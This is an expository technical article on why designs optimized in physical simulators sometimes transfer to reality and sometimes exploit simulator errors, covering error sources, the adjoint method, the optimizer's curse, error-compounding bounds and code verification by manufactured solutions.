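# Why optimized designs transfer from some physical simulators and exploit the errors of others

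## What it means for an optimized design to transfer or to exploit its simulator

In simulation-based design optimization, a computer searches for a design by scoring candidates in a simulator. The design may be the shape of a wing, the layout of an optical chip or the gait of a robot. The simulator is a program that predicts how a candidate would perform, either by solving equations or by using a learned approximation. A second program, the optimizer, proposes a candidate and uses its predicted score to pick the next one, often for thousands of rounds before anyone builds anything.

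Some optimized designs work when built. In *Inverse design and demonstration of a compact and broadband on-chip wavelength demultiplexer*, Piggott, Lu and colleagues (2015) had an optimizer arrange silicon and air in a square 2.8 micrometres wide to send two wavelengths of light into different channels. The chips they made split the light as intended. Other designs score well only because the simulator is wrong. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, describes swimmers simulated by the computer-graphics researcher Karl Sims. Some reached unrealistic speeds by twitching small body parts so fast that errors in the simulator's time steps gave them energy that a real swimmer would not get.

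A design transfers when it performs about as well in reality as it did in the simulator. An exploit is a design whose simulated score depends on an error in the simulator. Differences in the physics may explain the contrast between the splitter and the swimmers. The equations for light in a chip are linear, and engineers have long experience of solving them, while a simulator of moving bodies needs simplified rules for contact, friction and the passage of time. It is not yet clear how far this explanation holds.

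### Where error enters a simulation

*Error and Uncertainty in Modeling and Simulation* (Oberkampf, DeLand and colleagues, 2002) divides simulation into phases that run from a conceptual model of the system through mathematics, discretization and programming to a numerical solution. The choices made in each phase can add their own errors to a design's simulated score.

Model-form error is the difference between reality and the exact solution of the chosen equations. The US National Research Council's *Sources of Uncertainty and Error* (2012) gives the example of an aluminium rod that strikes an aluminium plate at high speed. The laws of conservation of mass, momentum and energy apply with very little uncertainty. But the analyst also assumes that the metal behaves as a compressible fluid under the pressure of the impact, ignores its strength, and needs approximate values for its viscosity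 and thermodynamic properties. Such assumptions often hold over a far narrower range of conditions than the conservation laws do, and the assumption with the narrowest range limits where the prediction can be trusted. Similarly, nobody doubts Maxwell's equations at the scale of an optical chip, but a simulation also needs a refractive index for the silicon and a shape for its etched edges.

Computers cannot handle a field at infinitely many points, so the next link replaces the equations with a finite set of relations on a grid and in time steps. Discretization error is the difference between the exact solution of the equations and the solution computed this way. Sims's swimmers drew their energy from this link. In *Verification*, Roy gives the example of a simple scheme for one-dimensional heat flow. Its leading error terms are proportional to the time step and to the square of the grid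 spacing, so halving the time step halves the first term and halving the spacing cuts the second to a quarter. Roy adds that discretization error is often the largest numerical error and is hard to estimate in practical problems.

Writing the simulator's program can introduce bugs, which the National Research Council treats as normal in any complex code. A 1997 simulation of aircraft braking on a carrier deck had a bug in its force calculation. Numbers too large to store rolled over to zero, so the program could treat an enormous force as no force. Running a program adds two smaller errors, because an iterative solver stops before it has fully converged and the machine rounds every value to a fixed number of digits.

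Engineers check a simulator in three separate ways. Code verification tests whether the program solves its equations correctly, solution verification estimates the numerical error in a particular result, and validation compares computed results with physical measurements. All three checks cover particular cases, but an optimizer moves on to designs that nobody has checked. Good results on the tested cases help only if the error stays small as the design changes.

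### Why an optimized design disappoints

An error in that chain is only one reason a finished object may fall short. The designer may have left a requirement out of the objective, or the finished object may differ from the design.

A little notation keeps these apart. Let S(p) be the simulated score of a design p, with higher scores better, and let R(p) be the score that p would earn in reality if someone built it exactly. Let q be the object that actually comes out of the workshop. The measured shortfall is then

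S(p) − R(q) = [S(p) − R(p)] + [R(p) − R(q)].

The term S(p) − R(p) is the simulator's error on that design, and exploits appear in this term. The term R(p) − R(q) is the score lost to imperfect manufacture. Neither term includes the effect of an omitted requirement, because the object can match its predicted score perfectly and still be useless.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes a search that exploited an error in its simulator. The computer scientist William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using a well-vetted model of the forces between them. The search put all the atoms at the same point in space, where the model gave a very low energy. The physicists patched the model to forbid this, and the next run found low energy in another arrangement that broke a different physical law. Another group evolved a lens system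 that met its formal specification and beat two families of supposedly near-optimal designs by a factor of two, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick because the specification did not limit thickness. The paper classes both cases as misspecified objectives. The difference between them matters for transfer because a better physical model would have prevented the carbon result but not the thick lens.

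Piggott and colleagues attribute the gap between their splitter's simulated and measured performance to imperfect manufacture; two holes about 100 nanometres across were missing from the finished device. Measuring the finished device gives only the sum of the simulator's error and the effect of differences in the object made. Separating the two requires imaging the device as built and simulating that shape, or recomputing the original design with a more accurate solver. Later sections group cases by whether the cause is simulator error, an omitted requirement or a difference in the object made.

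### Evolutionary search and gradient search

An evolutionary algorithm scores each candidate in a population with a fitness function, such as how far a simulated robot walks before it falls. It then copies and recombines the best candidates, adds random mutations, and repeats the process. It uses only the score from the simulator, so the search can continue even if the simulator contains discontinuities, special cases and bugs.

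Gradient search usually keeps one candidate. It computes how a small change in each design parameter would change the score, shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that improves it, and repeats. The score has to vary smoothly enough to have a slope, but the search can adjust a very large number of parameters at once and reach a good design after relatively few simulations. In *Adjoint method and inverse design for nonlinear nanophotonic devices*, Hughes, Minkov and colleagues (2018) evaluated 2,000 structures to reach their final design for an optical switch, and had a reasonably good one after a few hundred.

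This difference complicates any comparison between kinds of physics. Designers of optical chips mostly use gradients, while the best-known exploits of physics engines come from evolution. A mutation can produce a design that triggers an isolated bug no gradient leads to, which a search moving in small steps from its starting point would probably miss. The good record of optics may therefore be partly due to the optimizer rather than to Maxwell's equations. The thick lens is a small piece of evidence against this, because an evolutionary search ran freely on an optical problem and found a gap in the specification, with no sign of an error in the optics.

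### The adjoint method

Gradient search over thousands of parameters would be impractical if each parameter's slope required a separate simulation. The adjoint method computes the gradient with respect to all design parameters with about as much computation as one extra simulation. Johnson (2006) derives the method in a few lines in *Adjoint Methods*, lecture notes from MIT.

After discretization, a linear simulation is a system of equations

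A(p) x = b.

The vector x holds the unknown field, such as the electric field at every grid point or the displacement of every node of a structure. The vector b is the source or load, and the matrix A contains the physics together with the design parameters p₁, p₂ and so on. The score is some function g(x). Differentiating the system with respect to one parameter pᵢ, with b fixed, gives

(∂A/∂pᵢ) x + A (∂x/∂pᵢ) = 0, and so ∂x/∂pᵢ = −A⁻¹ (∂A/∂pᵢ) x.

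By the chain rule, the slope of the score is

dg/dpᵢ = −(dg/dx) A⁻¹ (∂A/∂pᵢ) x.

Worked out from the right, this formula requires a new solution of the linear system for every parameter. But the product (dg/dx) A⁻¹ on the left is the same for all of them. Call it λᵀ. To find it, solve the transposed system once,

Aᵀ λ = (dg/dx)ᵀ,

and every component of the gradient follows by multiplication:

dg/dpᵢ = −λᵀ (∂A/∂pᵢ) x.

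Computing the whole gradient requires solving once for x and once for λ, whether the design has ten parameters or a million. The transposed system has the same size and the same eigenvalues as the original, so it is no harder to solve. In many optical problems A equals its own transpose, so the second simulation is the original one with a different source, as Hughes and colleagues point out.

Two springs in a line make a small example. A spring of stiffness k₁ joins a wall to node 1, a spring of stiffness k₂ joins node 1 to node 2, and a force of one unit pulls each node away from the wall. The displacements satisfy

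(k₁ + k₂) x₁ − k₂ x₂ = 1

−k₂ x₁ + k₂ x₂ = 1.

With k₁ = 2 and k₂ = 1, the matrix A has rows (3, −1) and (−1, 1), and the solution is x = (1, 2). Let the score be g = x₂, the displacement of the free end, which the designer wants to be small. Then dg/dx = (0, 1), and the transposed system

3λ₁ − λ₂ = 0

−λ₁ + λ₂ = 1

has the solution λ = (0.5, 1.5). The stiffness k₁ appears only in the top left entry of A, so dg/dk₁ = −λ₁x₁ = −0.5. The stiffness k₂ appears in all four entries, and dg/dk₂ = −(λ₁ − λ₂)(x₁ − x₂) = −1. This system is small enough to check by hand. Its exact solution is x₂ = 2/k₁ + 1/k₂, whose derivatives at these values are −0.5 and −1.

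The method extends beyond linear systems. *Matrix-Free Least Squares Solvers* (2025) states it for any algorithm whose output satisfies a set of constraints. The equation for λ is linear even when the simulation is nonlinear. When a simulation advances through time, the computer solves the equation for λ backward from the end, which Johnson warns usually requires storing the simulation's whole history.

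The matrix A in the derivation is the discretized matrix that the program uses, so the gradient is the slope of the computed score, not of the design's real performance. If part of that score is numerical error, the gradient includes the slope of the error, and the search follows that slope too.

### The strong and the weak form of the claim

The strong form of the claim examined here is that linear, well-tested physics is safe to optimize against. If so, an optimizer using a solver for electromagnetics or small-strain elasticity (deformations so slight that stress stays proportional to strain) would find no errors worth exploiting, whatever designs it tried.

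Under the weak form, transfer depends on how large the simulator's error is, how many of the designs open to the optimizer it affects, and how smoothly it varies from one design to the next, so no branch of physics guarantees it. An error that adds nearly the same amount to every design leaves their ranking unchanged, even if it is large. The carbon model, by contrast, was accurate at ordinary distances between atoms but badly wrong at zero distance, which the optimizer was free to choose. On this view, linear solvers do well because their errors are small and even, and only where that is true.

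Because the equations are linear in the field, doubling the load on any one design doubles the response, so a test of the solver at one load covers every load. That test does not extend to other designs, because the equations are still nonlinear in the design. In the spring example, doubling both forces doubles x₂ from 2 to 4, but doubling k₁ from 2 to 4 lowers x₂ to 1.5, whereas a linear extrapolation from the gradient would predict 1. The same is true in optics. The optimizer sets the permittivity, the material's response to an electric field, at each point of the chip. The permittivity multiplies the unknown field, so the field depends on the inverse of a matrix that contains the design. In *Nanophotonic Inverse Design with SPINS*, Su, Vercruysse and colleagues (2019) ran 297 optimizations of a wavelength splitter from random starting points and arrived at many different structures. Most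 of them transmitted between 80% and 90% of the light at both wavelengths, but one transmitted only about 60%.

That inverse can also magnify a fixed error. Suppose the simulator overstates k₁ by 0.01. The computed displacement is then off by about 0.005 at k₁ = 2 but by about 1.8 at k₁ = 0.1, more than 350 times as much, even though the physics is equally linear and the error in the matrix is the same. A designer who wants a stiff structure will avoid such soft springs, but one who wants a strong resonance may move toward the designs where the matrix is closest to having no inverse.

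A single linear problem in which an optimizer exploits the solver's error is enough to refute the strong form. The weak form is harder to test, because someone can explain any failure afterward by saying the error was too large or too uneven. A designer can test it by measuring the error before building anything and predicting from the result whether the best design will still outperform its closest rivals once built. One way to measure the error is to recompute those designs on a finer grid or with an independent solver.

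## The theory of what an optimizer gains from a model's errors

Part of the question of how accurate a simulator must be is purely mathematical, and the answers to that part apply equally to a solver for Maxwell's equations, a rigid-body engine and a neural network fitted to data.

We assume the workshop builds every design exactly, so the simulator's error, S(p) − R(p), is the only gap between predicted and real performance. Let B be the design with the highest real score, and let C be the design with the highest simulated score, which the optimizer chooses. If C's real score is lower than B's, C is a false optimum, and the loss from building it instead of B is R(B) − R(C). The shortfall, S(C) − R(C), is the amount by which C's real score falls below its simulated score.

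### The 2e bound

Suppose the simulator errs by at most e on every design that the optimizer may choose. This is a uniform error bound, and it guarantees that C is within 2e of the true best:

R(B) ≤ S(B) + e ≤ S(C) + e ≤ R(C) + 2e.

The first and last steps use the error bound, once for B and once for C. The middle step holds because C has the highest simulated score. If the search stops at a design whose simulated score is slightly below the highest, the possible loss grows by that difference.

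*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) derives the same bound for AI agents that use a model to choose among candidates, and adds that there is no loss if the best candidate leads all others by more than 2e. The factor of two is necessary, as an example in *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows. Two options have real scores of 2e and 0. The model gives both a score of e, so it is never wrong by more than e, but breaking the tie the wrong way loses 2e.

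Most of Su and colleagues' wavelength splitters transmitted 80% to 90% of the light. If the solver they used were accurate to within one percentage point on every design, the splitter with the best simulated score would transmit at most two points less than the best one available. With errors of up to five points, the difference could reach ten points, the full width of that range.

### Why only two errors count

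The loss splits exactly into three parts:

R(B) − R(C) = [R(B) − S(B)] + [S(B) − S(C)] + [S(C) − R(C)].

The middle part is never positive, so the loss is at most the amount by which the simulator underrates B plus the amount by which it overrates C. An error shared by all designs cancels because it enters these two remaining parts with opposite signs. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, use this split to compare policies, which are rules for choosing an action in each situation. Ávila Pires and Szepesvári (2016), in *Policy Error Bounds for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Factored Linear Models*, trace the idea to Whitt (1978). They cite it against sceptics who think a model must be accurate everywhere to be usable for planning.

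Nobody knows in advance which design will turn out to be C, but after the search the designer can recompute or measure C and find out how much the simulator overrated it. The designer can't check B this way, because if the simulator gives an excellent design a poor score, the optimizer passes over it and nobody builds it. Collections of exploits therefore contain only overrated designs, and we can't tell from them how many good designs a simulator's errors have hidden.

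### One bad design in a million

A uniform bound on error is hard to get for a model fitted to data. Ávila Pires and Szepesvári note that worst-case error tends to fall slowly during learning, and that most learning algorithms minimize some kind of average error. A bound on average-case error, the mean over a fixed sample of designs, is a much weaker guarantee.

Suppose a million designs have real scores from 0 to 50, and a simulator scores all of them correctly except one, which it scores at 100 when its real score is 0. The mean error is only 0.0001, and a designer who tests 1,000 designs at random has a 99.9% chance of seeing no error. An optimizer that searches all million designs will choose the flawed one, which falls 100 short of its simulated score and 50 short of the best real design. An optimizer that looks at only 1,000 random designs would miss the flawed one 99.9% of the time,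 so a weak search gives some protection.

### A million small errors

Even small, common errors can mislead an optimizer. Suppose the million designs are all equally good, and the simulator's errors on them are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. The winner is the design with the largest error, which averages about 4.9s. Choosing it loses nothing, because the designs are equally good, but it will perform far worse than the simulator predicted.

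A short argument limits this effect for any number N of designs. Let M be the largest error and E[M] its average. For any positive number t,

exp(t E[M]) ≤ E[exp(tM)] ≤ N exp(t²s²/2).

The first step is Jensen's inequality: the exponential curve bends upward, so the average of the exponentials is at least the exponential of the average. The second step replaces the largest of N terms with the sum of all N, each of which averages exp(t²s²/2) when the errors are normal. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives E[M] ≤ (ln N)/t + ts²/2. The right side is smallest at t = √(2 ln N)/s, where the bound becomes

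E[M] ≤ s√(2 ln N).

For a million designs this is 5.3s, a little above the actual 4.9s. For a billion it is 6.4s, so when errors are normal, searching a thousand times as many designs adds little to the shortfall.

Heavy-tailed errors, in which extreme values are much more common, behave very differently. Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) gives F(v)ᴺ as the probability that the largest of N independent errors is below v, where F(v) is the probability that any single error is below v. Suppose errors are equally likely to be positive or negative, and their size exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for every x above 1. Their standard deviation is then about 1.7. Setting F(v)ᴺ to one half with N equal to a million gives v ≈ 90, so in half of all searches the simulator overrates the winner by more than 90, or 52 standard deviations. With a thousand times as many candidates,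 that error would be 10 times as large. A test of 100 random designs would typically find no error larger than about 5.

### The optimizer's curse and its correction

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, describe the same effect in decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of each option and recommend the highest. Even if every estimate is right on average, the estimate for the chosen option is too high on average. Ben-Haim's proof takes one line:

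S(C) − R(C) ≥ S(C) − R(B) ≥ S(B) − R(B).

The first inequality holds because B is really the best option, and the second because C has the highest estimate. B is the same option whatever the estimates are, so if the estimates are unbiased, the right-hand side averages zero. The average shortfall on the left therefore cannot be negative.

The average shortfall is 0.85 standard deviations for three equally good options with independent normal errors, and 1.54 for ten. It shrinks when the options differ in true value. With three options spaced one standard deviation apart, the analyst picks the best one 73% of the time and the average shortfall is 0.54. At a spacing of three, the figures are 98% and 0.07. The 2006 paper gave the shortfall at a spacing of one as 0.22 instead of 0.54, which Smith and Winkler (2007) traced to an error in their simulation model in *Correction to "The Optimizer's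 Curse"*. These results suggest that the curse is worst late in a design search, when the remaining candidates are nearly equal.

Their remedy is Bayesian. Before looking at the simulated scores, the analyst writes down a prior distribution for the real ones. Bayes' rule combines the two, and the analyst chooses the option with the highest posterior mean, the expected real score given everything observed. If real scores have mean m and variance τ², and the errors are independent and normal with variance s², the posterior mean is

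m + w(S(p) − m), with w = τ²/(τ² + s²).

The formula pulls each score toward m, more strongly when the simulator is noisy. If the prior and the error variance are correct, the expected shortfall is zero, because the posterior mean already takes into account the scores that determined the choice. In the example of a million equal designs, τ is zero, so w is zero and the correction removes the whole 4.9s.

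The correction changes which design is chosen only when the simulator is more reliable for some designs than for others. If w is the same for every design, it just lowers expectations. For example, if m is 0, a design that scores 10 with w = 0.5 has a posterior mean of 5, and a design that scores 8 with w = 0.9 has a posterior mean of 7.2, so the second is chosen.

Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply these distributions. A wrong prior leaves part of the curse in place. For example, an analyst who assumed τ = s for the million equal designs would still overestimate the value of the chosen design by about 2.4s.

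### The density ratio

An average-case error does give a guarantee if the optimizer ends up among designs like the tested ones. Let t(p) be the probability that the tester draws design p, and u(p) the probability that the search ends there. The average size of the error for the search is

Σ u(p) |S(p) − R(p)| = Σ t(p) [u(p)/t(p)] |S(p) − R(p)|,

which is at most the largest value of u(p)/t(p) times the average error in testing. The quantity u(p)/t(p) is the density ratio. In the example with one bad design, the tester draws each design with probability one in a million and the search always ends at the flawed one. The ratio there is a million, and a million times 0.0001 is 100, exactly the error that the optimizer finds. If the search reaches a design that the tester could never have drawn, the ratio is infinite and the guarantee disappears.

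Strong search makes the ratio very large. Choosing the best of N random candidates makes the top designs up to N times as likely as they were in the random sample. The number of parameters has an even larger effect. Suppose the tester draws each of d parameters independently from a normal distribution, and the search shifts each mean by one standard deviation. The density ratio, averaged over the designs searched, is then eᵈ, which is about 22,000 for ten parameters and more than 10⁴³ for a hundred. Gradient search in optics and structural mechanics often adjusts thousands of parameters. A small average solver error on random designs therefore cannot explain why those designs transfer, when they do.

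Fannjiang and Listgarten (2020) study this problem in *Autofocused oracles for model-based design* for proteins and materials, where a model fitted to measurements replaces laboratory tests. They show that a small average error over the designs being searched would guarantee that the predicted score is close to the true one, but say it is not clear how to estimate that error. Their method retrains the model as the search moves, weighting each old measurement by its density ratio. These weights can have very high or even infinite variance. If one of 1,000 measurements has a weight of 1,000 and the rest have a weight of 1, the effective sample size by the standard formula, (Σw)²/Σw², is about 4.

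A cleverer selection rule cannot remove the problem in general. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyze a system that samples N answers from a language model and returns the one that an imperfect scoring model rates highest. Let K be the average density ratio between the good answers the system might hope to match and the answers it samples. For any selection rule, they prove, some pair of true and modelled scores leads to a loss of at least

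¼ √(K × mean squared error).

This is a worst case, and an actual model's errors may do less harm. But when the researchers tried the method on a set of mathematics problems, accuracy rose with N at first and later fell, while the modelled score stayed high. A pessimistic rule, which makes answers less likely to be chosen where the model is less reliable, avoided the decline.

### How errors compound over time

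A robot's gait is a sequence of decisions, and each simulated step starts from the result of the one before. The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, bounds how much the simulator's errors can change the total score. Suppose a run lasts H steps, each step earns between 0 and 1 point, and the simulator predicts rewards perfectly. Suppose also that, in any situation, it misplaces at most a fraction d of the probability when predicting the next state.

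Start the real and the simulated run in the same state under the same policy. After one step, their probability distributions overlap by at least 1 − d. The next step preserves at least 1 − d of that overlap, so after t steps the overlap is at least (1 − d)ᵗ. The part outside the overlap can change the expected reward of that step by at most one point. Adding up the steps gives

|simulated total − real total| ≤ Σ [1 − (1 − d)ᵗ] ≤ d H(H − 1)/2,

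where t runs from 0 to H − 1. The last expression is the usual form of the lemma, and it grows with the square of the horizon H. The sum in the middle is Lobel and Parr's tighter version. With an error of 1% per step, the two bounds are:

| Steps | Highest possible score | Usual bound on the error | Tighter bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 100 | 49.5 | 36.6 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,995 | 900 |

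At 1,000 steps the usual bound is larger than any possible score, because it keeps counting new errors in runs that have already gone wrong.

The tighter bound is the lowest that can hold in general. For example, suppose a robot earns a point for every step on which it is standing. In the simulator it never falls, but in reality it has a 1% chance of falling at each step and cannot get up. Over 100 steps, it scores 100 in the simulator and an average of 63.4 in reality, a difference of 36.6. With an error this large, the 2e bound guarantees only that the policy that scores best in the simulator will have a real score within about 73 points of the best possible.

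When the state is a position rather than a probability, the growth of the error depends on how much each simulated step expands or shrinks small differences between states. Let ε be the largest error the simulator makes in one step, and let L be the largest factor by which one simulated step can multiply the distance between two nearby states. The error after a step is at most L times the error before it, plus ε.

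 *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) sums these contributions over k steps and finds a total error of at most

ε (1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹).

An error of one millimetre per step for 100 steps adds up to at most 10 millimetres if L is 0.9, as in a heavily damped system, and at most 100 millimetres if L is 1. If L is 1.1, the bound is about 138 metres, which is too large to be useful for a robot. A long horizon therefore adds little error in a system that damps out differences, but it can add a great deal in one that amplifies them, such as a robot balancing on one leg.

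A solver for static elasticity, or for light at a single frequency, computes the whole field in one solution, so it has no time steps over which a small error can grow. This is a theoretical reason to expect errors to cause less trouble than in a rigid-body engine, although a nearly singular matrix can also magnify a small error.

### Why the bounds can be too gloomy

The simulation lemma treats a simulated run as unrecoverable once it goes wrong, but many recover. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) describes a tighter bound based on "hallucinated error". To measure this error, one runs the model and the real system side by side with the same actions and checks at each step whether the model predicts the next real state from its own, possibly wrong, state.

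For example, a simulator might put a falling ball in the wrong place at step 5 but have it at rest in the right place by step 20. In a 100-step run without discounting, the older bound counts the mistake against all 96 steps from step 5 onward, while the hallucinated bound counts only the 15 steps on which the simulated and real positions differ. Talvitie's result requires a deterministic system and a policy that ignores the current state, so it covers a robot that repeats a fixed gait but not one that reacts to its sensors.

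Talvitie goes further and compares only the rewards in the two runs, since a wrong state does no harm if it gets the right score. His example is a simple video game in which a ship earns 10 points for hitting a target and 20 for hitting its centre. The model predicts each pixel from a small patch around it. For some pixels, that patch doesn't include the approaching bullet, so the model draws a garbled explosion that never occurs in the real game. Even a reward function that is correct on every real screen doesn't define a reward for this one. For planning, the best reward is probably 20. Anyone who writes a score for a physical simulator has the same problem with impossible states, such as two atoms at one point.

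### Errors on good and bad trajectories

Nair, Savarese and Finn (2020), in *Goal-Aware Prediction*, work out how much error in predicted cost a planner can tolerate on each action sequence. Their planner picks the sequence with the lowest predicted cost. Its choice will be within ε of the best if the error on the best sequence is less than ε, and the error on each sequence more than ε worse than the best is less than that sequence's extra cost minus ε. If the best cost is 1 and ε is 0.5, the planner can tolerate an error of less than 0.5 on a sequence that costs 2, and less than 8.5 on one that costs 10.

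They tested this on a simulated task of moving to a random goal in a square. The planner chose among 100 action sequences, and they added noise to one tenth of the sequences at a time, from the best tenth to the worst, with 500 trials for each setting. Noise in the predicted motion hurt performance badly when it affected the best tenth and made little difference elsewhere. Noise added directly to the predicted costs also did more harm on good sequences than on bad ones, except when only the best tenth was noisy. Performance was still reasonable in that case, because the noise sometimes gave one of the best few sequences an even lower cost, and the planner chose it.

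The result depends on errors being smaller than the gaps between candidates. In the experiment, very large noise on bad sequences did reduce performance, and the single design overrated by 100 is an extreme example of such an error. A designer can ignore moderate errors on poor designs, but not errors large enough to make a poor design look like the best.

### What the theory needs from measurement

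These inequalities contain no physics. They take the size of the model's errors as an input, and even that size is not enough to judge a choice. Zhu and colleagues prove that an arbitrarily small prediction error can reverse the ranking of two nearly tied actions. They also construct a model that is as wrong as possible about what happens next but still computes the exact value of every policy.

The average shortfall depends heavily on how strongly the errors of different designs are correlated. Suppose every pair of errors in the example of a million equal designs has correlation r. Each error is then the sum of a part common to all designs and an individual part with standard deviation s√(1 − r). The common part averages zero and does not affect which design wins, so the average shortfall drops from 4.9s to 4.9s√(1 − r). A solver whose errors have a standard deviation of 5 and a correlation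 of 0.99 would overrate its winner by about 2.4 on average, compared with 4.9 for a solver five times as accurate but with independent errors.

Correlation between the errors of similar designs can also help a gradient search find an error. For example, if a simulator overrates a design by steadily more as a strut gets thinner, the search moves toward ever thinner struts. We cannot work out from theory how a given simulator's errors are correlated.

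Random testing can only put an upper limit on how often large errors occur. If 1,000 random designs show no large error, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence, or 3,000 designs in a million. Ruling out these errors requires a mathematical argument about the solver.

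## Mathematical checks on solvers and the error bounds they give

A mathematical argument about a solver applies to a program only if the program correctly implements the method the argument describes. With even one mistyped coefficient, the argument may no longer apply. Engineers therefore start with code verification, mainly by running the program on test problems with known answers.

### Manufactured solutions

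Exact solutions of realistic problems are rare, and those available are often too simple to test much. Roy's *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation* gives the example of a fluid between two parallel plates, one of which slides. The velocity changes linearly across the gap, so its second derivative is zero and the viscous term of the equations vanishes. A program could get that term badly wrong and still pass the test.

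The method of manufactured solutions starts from the answer. The tester picks a smooth function, substitutes it into the equation, and adds whatever is left over as a source term. The function then solves the modified equation exactly. It doesn't have to be physically realistic, because the test concerns only the mathematics. Roache (2019), in *The Method of Manufactured Solutions for Code Verification*, works through the equation

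∂u/∂t + u ∂u/∂x − α ∂²u/∂x² = 0

with the chosen solution u = A + sin(x − Ct). Writing B for x − Ct, the source term that makes this solution exact is

Q = −C cos B + (A + sin B) cos B + α sin B.

He then uses the same function to test a program for a different equation, and only the source changes.

A simpler case shows the whole procedure. Take steady heat conduction in a rod of length 1 with conductivity 1 and both ends held at zero temperature:

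−u″ = f.

If the chosen solution is u = sin(πx), then f = π² sin(πx). The standard scheme divides the rod into cells of width h and replaces u″ at each grid point with (uᵢ₋₁ − 2uᵢ + uᵢ₊₁)/h². In theory its error is proportional to h², so its order of accuracy is 2. The observed order is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the program's errors on two grids, one twice as fine as the other. The table gives the error at the middle of the rod, where the exact answer is 1, for a correct program and two programs with mistakes.

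| Program | h = 1/4 | h = 1/8 | h = 1/16 | Order from the last two grids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.0530 | 0.0130 | 0.0032 | 2.01 |
| Conductivity 1% too low | 0.0637 | 0.0232 | 0.0134 | 0.80 |
| Source averaged over the two neighbouring points | −0.2554 | −0.0642 | −0.0161 | 2.00 |

On the coarsest grid, the wrong conductivity only raises the error from 5.3% to 6.4%, which a tester could easily overlook. On finer grids, the error levels off near 1% and the observed order of accuracy falls toward zero. The averaged source makes the error five times as large, but the error still shrinks at the right rate, so the program passes. Krueger, Mousseau and Hassan note in *Local Truncation Error-Informed Code Verification* that the method in general misses coding errors of the same order as the numerical scheme.

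Otherwise the test is very sensitive. In *Verification of Codes and Calculations*, Roache (1998) reports that a less accurate formula in a single corner cell of a commercial groundwater program reduced the observed order of accuracy of the entire solution from 2 to 1.

### The blind test at Sandia

Kambiz Salari and Patrick Knupp of Sandia National Laboratories tested the method on deliberate mistakes. Knupp planted errors in a program for compressible and incompressible fluid flow that Salari had written and verified. Salari then tested each version without knowing what Knupp had changed. In one of the 21 cases, Knupp had changed nothing. According to Roache, Salari detected all ten mistakes that would have affected the program's accuracy, along with several less serious ones.

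Several formal mistakes went undetected, as expected. A mistake that only makes an iterative solver converge more slowly, for example, leaves the final answer correct. Sandia National Laboratories' *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* claims in its abstract that the procedure can identify any coding mistake that affects the order of accuracy. The claim covers only code that the test runs. Roache notes that a line of code may limit some parameter to a range that the test never leaves. An optimizer might well leave that range, and the untested line would then take effect.

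Material boundaries are another weak point, because optimized structures and optical chips contain many of them. Many schemes that are second-order for smooth solutions drop to first order where the solution or the material jumps, so a program that passes a test with a smooth material may be much less accurate on the optimizer's designs. Testers can also manufacture solutions with jumps, but they have to treat the source term at the interface carefully.

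Some widely used programs have not been tested this strictly. Oberkampf and Trucano (2007), in *Verification and Validation Benchmarks*, found roughly 270 documented verification cases for ANSYS and ABAQUS, two commercial programs used mainly for structures. They praised the documentation but objected that the cases aimed to show "engineering accuracy" rather than to measure the numerical error. They found no comparable set for the commercial fluid-flow programs they examined. This somewhat supports the view that structural solvers are better tested than others, although a long list of cases is weaker evidence than a measured order of accuracy. NAFEMS, an association for engineering simulation, now advises rerunning a set of verification cases after every major solver release.

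### Estimating the error in one result

A verified program can still give a poor answer on a coarse grid. The standard technique for solution verification is Richardson extrapolation, which does not require the exact answer. It assumes that the result f on a grid of spacing h is

f(h) = f₀ + Chᵖ,

where f₀ is the exact value, p is the order and C is a constant. Three grids are enough to find all three unknowns.

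Suppose a simulator scores a design at 0.900 on a coarse grid, 0.975 on a grid twice as fine, and 0.99375 on one twice as fine again. The score rises by 0.075 and then by 0.01875. The ratio of these changes is 4, which is 2², so the observed order of convergence is 2. Each refinement removes three quarters of the remaining error, so the last change is three times the error that is left. That error is 0.01875 / 3 = 0.00625, and the extrapolated value is 0.99375 + 0.00625 = 1.000.

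The Grid Convergence Index turns the estimate into an error band by multiplying it by a safety factor F:

index = F × |relative change between the two finest grids| / (rᵖ − 1),

where r is the refinement ratio, here 2. Roache, who devised the index, recommends F = 1.25 when three or more grids confirm the order and F = 3 when there are only two. In the example the relative change is 0.01875/0.99375, or 1.89%, so the index is 1.25 × 1.89%/3, about 0.8%. With only the two finest grids and an assumed order of 2, it would be 1.9%. To bring the 0.8% down to 0.1%, the designer would need a grid 2.8 times as fine, which in three dimensions has about 22 times as many cells.

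The index is an error band "in a loose statistical sense", in Roache's words, rather than a proven bound. Roache compares F = 1 to a 50% error band on experimental data. The index also depends on the formula for f(h), which holds only when the grid is fine enough for the leading error term to dominate. Phillips and Roy (2014) state the same condition for Richardson extrapolation generally. Roache notes that almost any grid is fine enough for a simple Laplace equation, which describes steady heat flow without sources. A flow with a thin layer of slow fluid along a wall needs several grid points inside the layer for the estimate to be meaningful.

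The constant C also varies with the design and the quantity computed, so an optimizer that compares many designs on the same grid can rank them wrongly. On the middle grid, the design above scores 0.975. A second design with a much smaller C might score 0.980 on that grid and have an exact score of 0.982. The optimizer would choose the second design, although the first has an exact score 0.018 higher. Recomputing only the chosen design on a finer grid would not reveal the mistake, because its score would barely change. The designer has to recompute the designs with close scores too, or include an error estimate in the search.

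### Comparing a simulator with measurements

A finer grid cannot correct the wrong equations, so a simulator also needs validation. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers sets out a common procedure in its standard V&V 20. The comparison error is the simulated value minus the measured value,

E = S − D,

and the validation uncertainty combines the numerical error, the uncertainty in the inputs and the uncertainty in the measurement:

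u² = u_num² + u_input² + u_D².

The formula assumes that the three are independent. The standard then takes the model-form error to lie between E − u and E + u.

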